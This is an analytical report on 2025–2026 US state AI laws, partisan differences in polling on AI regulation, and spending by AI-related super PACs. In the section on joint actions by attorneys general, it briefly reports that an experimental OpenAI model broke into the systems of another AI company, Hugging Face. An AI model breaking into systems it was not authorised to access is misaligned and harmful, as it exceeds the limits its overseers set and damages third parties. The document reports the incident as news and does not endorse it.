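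The Tennessee House passed the companion version of Yager's bill on 16 April. The bill reached the Senate four days later, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). Nebraska's legislature passed a separate chatbot safety act 49 to 0, with every member voting, and Governor Jim Pillen, a Republican, signed it on 17 April, according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026).

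In Missouri, Republican state senator Joe Nicola wanted to make the owner or operator of an AI system liable for harm it caused. Two fellow Republicans stalled his bill by warning that the state could lose broadband funds, which MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws* puts at $900 million. Nicola then called the White House, where an official told him that the bill was too broad and some of its penalties too steep. By 10 April he was writing his eleventh version.

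Other Republican states, including Georgia, Idaho and Iowa, passed significant laws on chatbots. Georgia's *Senate Bill 540* requires companion chatbots to disclose certain information, check users' ages in some circumstances, and follow a protocol when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. It also covers chatbots built into other platforms, as Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) explains. Indiana's Republican governor signed limits on processing health claims with automated systems alone.

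### New laws in Illinois, California and New York

Illinois passed the most demanding new AI safety law of the year. SB 315, sponsored by Democratic state senator Mary Edly-Allen, requires large developers to publish how they measure and manage catastrophic risk, much as California and New York do. It also requires them to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they follow their own policies. Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it in July. According to Latham & Watkins, most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement takes effect a year later.

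The Daily Herald reported that the House vote was unanimous and that the only votes against the bill in the Senate came from five Republicans. The Senate total was 52 to 5. Democrats held 40 of the 59 seats, so 12 to 14 of the 19 Republicans must have voted yes. The gap between the parties' support was therefore 26 to 29 percentage points, compared with less than 6 for New York's RAISE Act a year earlier. The order could have made some Republicans more reluctant to support the bill, but the audit requirement explains their opposition equally well. TechNet, a technology industry group, objected to that requirement, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

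California followed on 9 September, when Gavin Newsom signed two laws on independent auditing. SB 813, by Democratic senator Jerry McNerney, requires a state agency to designate and regulate expert organisations that can verify the safety of AI systems. The agency has until January 2028 to write the criteria. AB 1405, by Democratic assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a register of AI auditors, who must be independent of the companies they assess. Both laws regulate auditors, while the Illinois law requires developers to be audited. The next day Newsom signed child safety laws that require companies to assess risks before releasing new chatbots. Companies found guilty of harming children can be fined up to $1 million per child.

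In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the agreed amendments to the RAISE Act in March. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that New York had dropped an audit requirement like Illinois's after months of talks in which industry had heavy influence.

Most Democratic states did not go this far. Connecticut protected whistleblowers at frontier developers but did not require developers to assess risks or report incidents. Democratic governors also continued to stop or weaken bills. In Colorado, Governor Jared Polis pressed legislators to narrow the discrimination law. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium on new data centres. In Arizona, Governor Katie Hobbs vetoed HB 2311, a companion chatbot bill, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). The December 2025 order does not explain the Maine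 and Arizona vetoes well, because its exceptions covered data centres and child safety.

### Joint letters and lawsuits

State officials also acted together, though often with few partners from the other party.

| Date | Action | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | 164 legislators ask Commerce to release leftover BEAD money | 20 | Nearly all the rest |
| 3 March 2026 | Legislators ask Trump to stop opposing state AI bills | More than 50 | 0 |
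| 12 June 2026 | Attorneys general of 42 states subpoena OpenAI | Some | Some |
| August 2026 | Attorneys general of 15 states question OpenAI about a security breach | 15 | 0 |
| 14 October 2026 | Attorneys general of eight states sue OpenAI | 7 | 1 |

The letter about BEAD was not a response to the order, because it came two days before Trump signed it, although the draft order had already leaked. Only about 12% of the signers were Republicans, according to the count in Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Want to Keep Non-Deployment Funds* (2025). *164 State Lawmakers Urge Release of Billions in Obligated BEAD Funds* (Casper, 2025) nevertheless describes the signers, who came from 28 states, as a bipartisan coalition. The signers wanted the money for purposes such as training workers and expanding telehealth, so their letter is poor evidence of what they thought about AI regulation.

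In a March letter, Republican legislators from 22 states objected to the pressure on Utah and said that state AI laws were consistent with conservative principles. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) notes that they also cited the order's own exceptions. The signers were only a little over 1% of the country's Republican state legislators, but they publicly criticized a president from their own party, which is politically riskier than voting for a popular bill.

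The June subpoena of OpenAI by 42 attorneys general must have had support from both parties, because neither party holds that many of the posts. Letitia James, New York's Democratic attorney general, served it for the coalition (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, had already sued OpenAI on 1 June. In August, a coalition led by Iowa demanded answers about an experimental OpenAI model that had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company.

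Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Arizona's Kris Mayes is the only Democrat among the eight attorneys general (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). The states accuse the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe while rushing its safety testing and exposing minors to harm. They want penalties and court orders that could halt advanced AI testing until OpenAI adopts particular safeguards. OpenAI answered that it had built protections for young users and wanted policies that applied to the whole industry, "not just one company" (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*).

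*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes a "notable partisan cast" in the October suits because all but one of the attorneys general are Republicans. It also notes that the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general in the 2023 litigation against Meta. But the June subpoena shows that Democrats were investigating OpenAI too, and some may have been waiting for the documents.

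The suits also gave Republican officials a way to confront an AI company without confronting Trump, because they rely mainly on general consumer protection law, while the order targets state AI laws. The Federal Trade Commission reportedly sent its own demands for safety documents to OpenAI and Anthropic on the same day.

### Did the order make state action more partisan?

The evidence for a partisan difference in AI laws as a whole is weak. Brennen found that 61% of states under full Republican control had enacted an AI law by 1 July 2026, compared with 69% of those under full Democratic control. These percentages correspond to 14 of 23 Republican states and 11 of 16 Democratic states, so two more Republican states with an AI law would have closed the gap.

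The number of states that had enacted AI laws by that date fell from 39 in 2025 to 29 in 2026. Federal pressure may have contributed, but Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, which could account for up to four of the ten.

If the threat to broadband money had been decisive everywhere, states with more to lose should have passed fewer laws. BEAD allocations fit this pattern slightly, averaging $742 million in states with new AI laws and $921 million in those without. Moving California to the group with new laws cuts the difference by nearly half, with averages of $780 million and $874 million. (Brennen's article assigns these last two figures to the wrong groups, since California's $1.86 billion allocation would raise the average of the group it joins.) Total allocations are also an imperfect measure of what states could lose, because the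 order threatens only the money left after construction.

The case that the order and the lobbying increased the partisan divide is stronger for AI safety laws. The administration stopped or narrowed Republican bills in three states, and it had less influence over Democratic leaders. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs an AI policy group, argued in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* (2026) that a governor or speaker at a "choke point" can be intimidated even when many legislators want a bill. This happened in Utah, where the House majority leader postponed a bill that a committee had approved unanimously. Louisiana also fits, because the governor's office asked legislators to withdraw bills, although none was an AI safety bill. In Tennessee, the White House went directly to the sponsor, who amended the bill.

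The effects of industry lobbying are hard to separate from those of federal pressure because lobbyists used the order as an argument. NetChoice, a technology trade group, told Tennessee legislators that the catastrophic risk provisions in Yager's bill fell outside the order's exception for child safety and were likely federal targets. Companies also fought the Illinois bill and lost, so lobbying alone does not explain why the Republican bills failed. But two leading developers supported the Illinois bill, which may have made it easier for Republicans there to vote for it.

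Some of the divide may also reflect real differences over policy. Giovanni Capriglione, the Republican who wrote Texas's TRAIGA, said that legislators disagree about whether to regulate what AI "could theoretically do" or only uses they are sure they want to prevent. His account fits the Texas law well, but it doesn't fit the Republicans Fiefia, Storer and Yager, who wanted developers to plan for dangers in advance.

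Their bills might have failed even without the order. No Republican legislature had enacted an AI safety law before it, and Illinois was the only Democratic state to join California and New York in enacting one in the first seven months of 2026. Utah's bill had the best chance of passing. Fiefia expects to continue the debate in 2027, perhaps with a stronger version.

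## Do Republican and Democratic voters disagree about AI?

Republican and Democratic voters disagree mainly about how worrying AI is. In 2026 polls, most people in both parties thought AI was developing too fast and that the government had done too little to regulate it. Democrats were about 20 percentage points more likely to hold each view, but the gap on familiar partisan issues is two to four times as large. In 2023, Republicans were the more worried party.

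### How large the gaps are

Most of the figures by party come from a few pollsters. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults from June 2025. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports a survey of another 5,119 adults from February 2026. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports interviews with 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago.

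The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys of about 1,300 adults each, one in February–March 2026 and the other in June–July 2026. Mostly the same people answered both. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports a September survey in which the online pollster YouGov asked how serious AI's risks are.

Two questions on other subjects give a sense of scale. Quinnipiac University Poll asked registered voters to judge the war with Iran (*60% of Voters Think U.S. Military Action Against Iran Was Not Worth*, 2026), and YouGov asked about a large increase in defence spending.

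| Topic | Answer | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General concern | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Seriousness | AI's risks are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Pace | AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| Regulation | Government has done too little | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 80% | 58% | 22 |
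| Trust | Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | Pew, February 2026 | 74% | 61% | 13 |
| Jobs | AI will have a negative effect on jobs | Annenberg, June–July 2026 | 66% | 50% | 16 |
| Who should lead | The federal government | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 57% | 47% | 10 |
| *For scale:* defence budget | Favour the increase | YouGov | 11% | 65% | 54 |
| *For scale:* Iran | Military action was not worth it | Quinnipiac, June 2026 | 93% | 17% | 76 |

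Gaps of a few points may be chance. Annenberg's summer survey included 643 Democrats and 515 Republicans. After allowing for the way Annenberg weighted the sample, the margin of error is about 5.0 points for Democrats and 5.6 for Republicans. The margin for the gap between them is therefore:

√(5.0² + 5.6²) ≈ 7.5 percentage points

The gaps on regulation and jobs are well outside that margin, unlike the gap on whether AI will be bad for the country over the next ten years (41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans thought it would be).

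### Both parties see a risk, but Democrats see a bigger one

Republican and Democratic voters look more divided when pollsters ask about very serious risks from AI than when they ask about any risk. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) survey, 85.2% of Democrats and 84.2% of Republicans considered AI at least somewhat risky for society, and the university called AI "a relatively nonpartisan issue." YouGov found a 24-point gap between the parties in the share who consider the risks very serious. The surveys used different samples and questions, but the most likely explanation is that most people in both parties see some risk and Democrats more often think it is severe.

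Polls largely agree on how many Americans think AI is moving too fast. AP-NORC found 64%, Pew 63% and Fox News about 60% of registered voters. Estimates of the gap between the parties vary more. YouGov (2026) found a gap of only 5 points around the start of June, with 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans saying AI was advancing too quickly. Another YouGov poll found a gap of 12 points, and AP-NORC's September poll found one of 22. The gap may have widened over the summer, or the pollsters' methods may explain the difference. In all three of these polls, most Republicans said AI was moving too fast.

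Polls by Pew, Annenberg and NBC News all found more negative than positive views of AI. In 2026 Pew found that 40% of adults expected AI to have a negative effect on society and 16% a positive one. Annenberg's figures for the effect on the country were 39% and 18%. The NBC News poll found that 46% of registered voters had a negative view of AI and 26% a favourable one, according to The Washington Times (2026). Gallup (2026) reported that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after improving for two years. Nearly four in ten adults in Gallup's poll thought AI does more harm than good, up from 31% a year earlier, according to Semafor.

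The best-known recent finding on catastrophic risk comes from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September. It found that 38% of people were very concerned, and 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI systems could threaten human survival. That 73% total is weak evidence about party differences, because if three in ten respondents were Republicans, all of the 25% who were not so concerned or not concerned at all could have been Republicans.

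### Support for safety rules

Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats almost certainly supported independent safety standards for AI developers, although the size of the gap between the parties is unknown. Quinnipiac found that 86% of respondents supported making developers meet such standards, even if this slowed development. If three in ten respondents were Republicans, about 53% of Republicans would have supported the standards even if everyone who did not was a Republican. Such standards would go further than the disclosure duties in California's SB 53.

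*Common Ground 2026* (2026), by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, also found agreement between the parties. Its surveys tested proposals that included regulating large-scale AI programs, and the domestic proposals came from bills in Congress. In nearly all the competitive states and districts surveyed, at least two-thirds of each party supported every proposal. AP-NORC found that about eight in ten adults, with similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority.

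Few voters in either party want less AI regulation. When Annenberg asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, only 8% of Democrats and 9% of Republicans answered "too much". Most Republicans who did not want more regulation thought the current amount was about right. Some Republican leaders in Washington, however, want to remove state rules before Congress has replaced them.

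Republicans and Democrats differ most about AI when it affects an issue that already divided the parties. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. Majorities of both parties expected it to harm children's safety online and privacy, with a gap of 9 points on each. On medical research, 57% of each party expected AI to help.

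### Little evidence on bias

Politicians disagree more clearly about algorithmic discrimination than about any other part of AI policy, but pollsters have asked voters little about it. One reason may be that many people don't know the vocabulary. Pew researcher Eileen Yam told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on AI, that Pew would not use the term "algorithmic bias" in a survey of the public.

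For *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Jungherr and Rauchfleisch surveyed 1,756 Americans about their support for adjusting AI output for different reasons. Support was highest for improving accuracy and safety, and lower for reducing bias. The researchers expected Republicans to resist adjustments against bias, because Republican leaders had attacked similar efforts on social media, but they found American opinion fairly uniform. Ideology mattered more for adjustments meant to make AI portray society as it ought to be.

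A small online survey by Clearer Thinking, a website on decision-making, found that conservatives worried slightly less than others about AI causing inequality and discrimination, though overall concern did not clearly differ by politics. Both studies are consistent with a modest gap on bias, but neither included a question about a law on unintentional discrimination like Colorado's. Such a question might divide voters more, since Democratic local officials in the survey by Hatz and colleagues were more supportive than Republicans of auditing hiring systems for bias.

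### Washington or the states?

Voters do not divide over federal and state power in the way their representatives do. Annenberg asked in February and March 2026 whether the federal government or state governments should take the lead on regulating AI:

| | Federal government | State governments | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57% | 15% | 28% |
| Independents | 45% | 17% | 38% |
| Republicans | 47% | 15% | 37% |

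Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want the federal government to lead on AI regulation, even though Democrats in Congress had voted unanimously against the moratorium on state AI laws. Republicans were no more likely than Democrats to want the states to lead, but they were more likely to be unsure.

These answers are weak evidence of whether respondents support preemption. Someone who wants the federal government to lead may want federal minimum standards that states can exceed, or a federal limit on how strict state rules can be. Many Democrats may have been thinking of a strong national law, which the moratorium did not contain.

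Poll results also depend heavily on the answer choices offered. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 who should oversee AI, 28% chose the technology industry, 26% state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. The states' share was much higher than in Annenberg's poll, and the federal share was lower, at 35% for Congress and the president combined. Politicians for and against federal control could each cite one of these polls.

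### What changed after Trump returned to office

A few pollsters have repeated their questions since 2023 or 2024. The next table subtracts the Republican figure from the Democratic one, because the size of the gap alone would not show whether the parties had switched places. A plus sign means that Democrats gave the more worried answer more often.

| Answer | Earlier | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
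| More concerned than excited | −13 (2023) | +1 (2025) | 14 |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI | −16 (2024) | +13 (2026) | 29 |
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop AI responsibly | −1 (2024) | +12 (2026) | 13 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity (liberals minus conservatives) | −3 (2023) | +17 (2026) | 20 |

The first three rows come from Pew. The last comes from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which groups people by ideology, so it only approximates a comparison by party.

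Confidence in government changed most, most likely because the presidency changed hands. Under Biden, 70% of Republicans and 54% of Democrats lacked confidence that the government would regulate AI effectively. By February 2026, with Trump in office, 61% of Republicans and 74% of Democrats lacked confidence. This shift may not show up at all in polls that report only the total. Fox News found that 63% of voters lacked faith in federal regulation of AI, almost the same share as in 2023.

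In response to another Pew question from March 2025, 36% of Democrats said they trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively and 54% said they trusted the European Union, which suggests that they were not losing faith in regulation itself. Among Republicans, 54% trusted the United States and 33% trusted the EU.

The change of president explains general concern about AI less well. The share of Democrats who were more concerned than excited rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023, while Biden was president, and only 5 points more by 2025. The Republican share's fall from 59% to 50% between 2023 and 2025 does fit Trump's return. These changes nearly cancelled out. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026), the share of all adults who were more concerned than excited was 52% in both 2023 and June 2026.

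The share of liberals worried that AI could end humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Liberals may have reacted to three years of alarming news while conservatives did not. Or the news may have worried conservatives too, but Trump's enthusiasm for AI offset that worry. The polls cannot show which explanation is right.

### Would voters follow their leaders?

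An experiment could show whether voters would divide over AI if party leaders did. Researchers would describe a bill to all respondents, such as one requiring safety tests for frontier models, and tell a random half that Trump opposed it. Any difference in support between the halves would measure the effect of that information. On other subjects, such experiments have often moved people towards their party's position, especially people who knew little about the policy. There seem to be no good estimates for AI policy, so the best evidence is what happened when leaders took a public position.

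The reversal in confidence suggests that many people judge AI regulation by who is in charge of it. But Republicans have not adopted all of Trump's views on AI. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, note that Trump had argued against slowing AI development because of competition with China. Most Republicans in the same poll still said AI was developing too fast.

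Data centres are a stronger example. The administration has promoted the expansion of AI infrastructure, yet the share of Republicans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 39% to 54% between Annenberg's two surveys. Democratic opposition rose from 57% to 69%, so the gap between the parties narrowed slightly. The president's view may matter less here because data centres are local projects with visible drawbacks. Voters might rely more on their party when judging a duty to publish a safety plan, which is much more remote from daily life.

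Neither party has a clear lead in voters' trust on AI. AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. In the NBC News poll, 33% thought both parties inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them. In a poll that Fox News (2026) reported in April, voters choosing between the two parties favored the Democrats by 51% to 46%, and 84% of Republicans chose their own party. Voters can thus fall back on party loyalty when a question offers no other answer, even if few would have said unprompted that one party was better.

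### How much weight the polls can bear

Question wording can change reported concern far more than party does. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults polled by YouGov (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth". A few months later, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that 76% of voters were worried that AI could threaten humanity. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group, tried to replicate YouGov's April findings with differently worded questions and found much less worry.

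The polls agreed more closely on the difference between the parties. The AI Policy Institute's poll found 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats worried about an existential threat, according to the Washington Examiner's *Most US voters more ‘concerned’ than ‘excited’ about artificial intelligence development*. YouGov's own figures for 2023 show the same three-point difference between conservatives and liberals. An advocacy group's poll may therefore be a fair guide to whether the parties differ, even if it is a poor guide to how many people are worried.

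Advocates can also choose their questions and publicise the answers that best support their case. The institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports its sample of 3,969 likely voters in eight states, its dates and its weighting. Readers can use these details to check how it found its respondents, but the details would not correct a leading question.

Many people have not thought much about the subject. A third of Annenberg's respondents were unsure whether Washington or the states should lead, and fewer than half of those in the Wisconsin survey had heard that AI can "hallucinate", or make things up. Opinions formed during an interview may change easily once campaigns start advertising on the issue.

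Support for safety rules may also shrink when people consider the drawbacks. Quinnipiac mentioned one drawback, slower development, but most of its respondents would not have seen that as a loss, since 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated and 47% wanted them to slow down. Pollsters could test support harder by mentioning higher prices, fewer new medicines or a Chinese lead. Fox News asked about competition with China in December 2025, and eight in ten voters still preferred careful development to moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but most Republicans preferred careful development.

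Even sincere worry about AI may not affect how people vote. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Of these voters, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% of all voters put AI among their two most important issues. Legislators who ignored the public's wishes on AI safety would have had little reason to fear losing votes over it.

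## What has campaign money done to the parties' positions?

Campaign money has probably done little so far to change either party's position on AI regulation. Two rival networks of AI donors spent about $64 million on the 2026 congressional elections, most of it in primaries, and both supported Republicans as well as Democrats. Democratic advertising against data centres, which cost more than twice as much, did more to make AI a partisan issue.

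### How super PACs work

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums to support or oppose candidates. It may not give money to candidates or coordinate its advertising with them. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC).

Nonprofits organized under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code do not have to name their donors. When one gives to a super PAC, voters may learn the nonprofit's name but not whose money it was.

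### The rival networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network launched in August 2025, says it wants a "national regulatory framework for AI". NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, calls this phrase a euphemism for blocking state AI laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave the network $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave $12.5 million. The network supports Democrats through a super PAC called Think Big and Republicans through another called American Mission.

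*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces the strategy to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that attacked pro-regulation candidates in 2024 and rewarded allies in both parties.

Public First formed a few months later to counter Leading the Future and supports stronger safety rules. Brad Carson, the former Democratic congressman, leads its Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats. Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, leads Defending Our Values, which supports Republicans.

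The table combines FEC data from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* and Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*. It covers spending up to about the start of December 2026.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Raised | $75.8 million | $29.7 million |
| Spent supporting Democrats | $10.6 million | $17.9 million |
| Spent supporting Republicans | $18.8 million | $7.0 million |
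| Spent opposing Democrats | $8.2 million | 0 |
| Spent opposing Republicans | 0 | $1.4 million |
| Total spent on races | $37.6 million | $26.4 million |

The amounts raised leave out transfers within each network. Citation Needed gives a higher total of $80.8 million for Leading the Future, but that appears to include $5 million that the main committee transferred to Think Big.

Both networks have announced much larger sums. Leading the Future said by April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Public First Action, the nonprofit behind Public First, said in June that it had raised $80 million. FEC filings cannot confirm either figure, because each network includes a nonprofit that does not have to disclose its donors.

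Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million on the condition that it not use the money to influence federal elections. By the end of September, the nonprofit had passed about $24 million to its super PACs. If it kept to the condition, nearly all the network's election money came from other donors, most of them unnamed. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* raised the problem of undisclosed donors when the sum was much smaller. Anthropic's gift may still have helped indirectly by covering other costs, which would free other donors' money for campaigns. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million of his own money to the Public First super PAC.

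Leading the Future faces a different complaint about secrecy. The Campaign Legal Center (2026), a watchdog group, told the FEC that its affiliates Think Big and American Mission were illegally hiding whom they paid.

Meta has concentrated on state elections. The Reform Compass' *Paying for Power* reports that Meta has more than $65 million in at least four super PACs, one of them for California. Two of these groups had spent only $1.6 million by early March, according to the tracker *AI PAC Independent Expenditures*.

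### The campaign against Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June 2026 Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the state Assembly, was one of several candidates. The district is so Democratic that the primary winner was almost certain to enter Congress.

Think Big spent $8.16 million against Bores. He was the only candidate in the country whom Leading the Future paid to oppose. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent $15.03 million supporting him, and two smaller AI-focused groups brought the total on his side to nearly $19 million, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

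Little of the early advertising was about AI policy. Think Big attacked Bores over his former job at Palantir, a data company whose software is used by ICE, the immigration enforcement agency. Bores had said he left because of Palantir's work for ICE, and his campaign sent a legal letter calling the advertisements false and defamatory.

Bores finished a close second to Micah Lasher. But Stan (2026) notes in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the result does not show that Democratic voters rejected safety rules. It is also unclear whether Think Big's money decided the race. Bores's supporters outspent Think Big by more than two to one, and the attacks made him much better known. Nathan Calvin of Encode pointed out that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, which he took as a sign that the group knew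 it was not responsible.

Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member would hardly affect federal AI law, and that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates. If so, the message did not stop Democrats in the states most active on AI safety. Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's audit requirement the month after Bores lost, and Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors in September. The message might have deterred less secure politicians from introducing bills, but there would be no record of those bills.

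### Republican primaries in Texas

American Mission had spent about $747,000 by late February on Chris Gober, a candidate for the Republican nomination in Texas's 10th district. That was less than a tenth of what Think Big spent against Bores, but it made up nearly half of all advertising for Gober. He won the nomination, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

Public First also helped a Republican in Texas's 9th district, where Defending Our Values spent about $905,000 supporting Alexandra Mealer and $98,000 opposing Briscoe Cain. Mealer won the May runoff by 69% to 31%, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*. Republican primary voters therefore nominated candidates backed by each network, and it is hard to infer a party position on AI from either result.

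In Oklahoma, both networks supported the Republican Kevin Hern. Transformer's *OK Senate* shows that Defending Our Values spent $808,000 on him and American Mission spent $474,000. Think Big also spent about $290,000 supporting Yvette Clarke, the New York Democrat who sponsored the AI Civil Rights Act, although her bill would impose the kind of duties the industry usually opposes. Such spending looks more like an attempt to win a future legislator's goodwill than to elect a committed ally.

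### Why a winning record is weak evidence of influence

By July, 25 of the 26 candidates Leading the Future supported who had faced a primary had won, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. Public First had won every race it entered except the one in New York. These records are less impressive because the networks often chose favourites. For example, Fox News reported that Trump had already endorsed two of the three Republicans in a $1.5 million round of spending by Leading the Future.

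The networks mostly avoided November races where their money might have changed the result. Sledge found in late October that they had put $50.7 million into primaries, mostly competitive ones, but only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections. After the election, Stan reported that most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races had lost.

Even a candidate who wins because of a super PAC may not change a party's position. To show that money changed a position, researchers would need to find legislators who moved towards a donor's view after receiving support or a threat, and compare them with similar legislators who received neither. Nobody appears to have published such a study on AI.

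### Data centres in the November elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026. Many of their candidates had campaigned against data centres, which they linked to high electricity bills and tax breaks for rich companies.

In South Carolina, Annie Andrews called the Republican senator Darline Graham "Data Center Darline" and defeated her. Leading the Future had spent $5.2 million supporting Graham, more than on any other candidate it backed. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Senator Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires, and also won. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) reports that Democrats who took a hard line on data centres also won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans.

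Democratic campaigns and their allies spent $140 million on advertising against data centres, according to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). Trump, by contrast, wrote in August that communities should refuse data centres only if they wanted to be "backwards and poor."

Three polls give different impressions of how much this mattered:

- CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters in its exit polls called data centres a major factor, though not the most important one.
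- Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, found that only 1% of voters named AI as what drove their vote, according to Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*.
- A poll for Climate Power, an advocacy group, gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in competitive areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026).

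The first two results are compatible because a voter can count data centres among several major factors and still care most about prices. The third shows which party voters preferred on the issue, not whether the issue changed anyone's vote. CBS News found that most opponents of data centres voted for Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed having one nearby and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. No published poll shows that the issue moved enough voters to matter in a close race, though it may have.

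Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost were "boosters". This would be stronger evidence if Newsweek had also given the share of boosters among the Republicans who kept their seats. Most of those who lost probably represented competitive districts, where a bad year for their party would have hurt them whatever their views on AI.

Local ballots show less division. Voters sided against development in 40 of 41 contests, and the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas. Andrew Mamo, who advises Democratic campaigns, said that two governors became more sceptical of data centres as the election approached: Greg Abbott, the Texas Republican, who lost, and Josh Shapiro, the Pennsylvania Democrat, who won.

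These campaigns were about the cost of power, water and land, so they are poor evidence of what voters or candidates thought about catastrophic risk, algorithmic discrimination or preemption.

### Does money on both sides keep AI bipartisan?

The two networks together split their spending fairly evenly, with $28.5 million supporting Democrats and $25.8 million supporting Republicans. Public First's spending mostly supported Democrats only because of the Bores race. In all other races, it spent about $7.0 million supporting Republicans and $2.9 million supporting Democrats.

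This spending could plausibly slow polarisation. Republicans who want safety rules and Democrats who oppose them can both expect some help in primaries. Because so many of the advertisements were about other subjects, they also gave voters little reason to associate AI regulation with one party.

Newsweek's scores fit this claim. The average Republican and Democrat in Congress were close on safety, regulation, jobs and national security, and differed clearly only on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 on a scale from 1 (sceptic) to 5 (booster). But the parties can have similar averages even if each is deeply divided. Members of both parties had also worked together on AI safety bills before either network existed, so the money did not create the overlap between them, though it may have helped to preserve it.

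### Does it push Republicans towards the industry?

Leading the Future favoured Republicans. It spent 64% of its candidate-support money on Republicans and nothing opposing them. The imbalance grew after July. Citation Needed's *Networks* shows that by then the network had spent $9.3 million supporting Republicans and $7.2 million supporting Democrats. It later spent about $9.5 million more supporting Republicans and $3.4 million more supporting Democrats, though Graham's race accounts for much of the difference.

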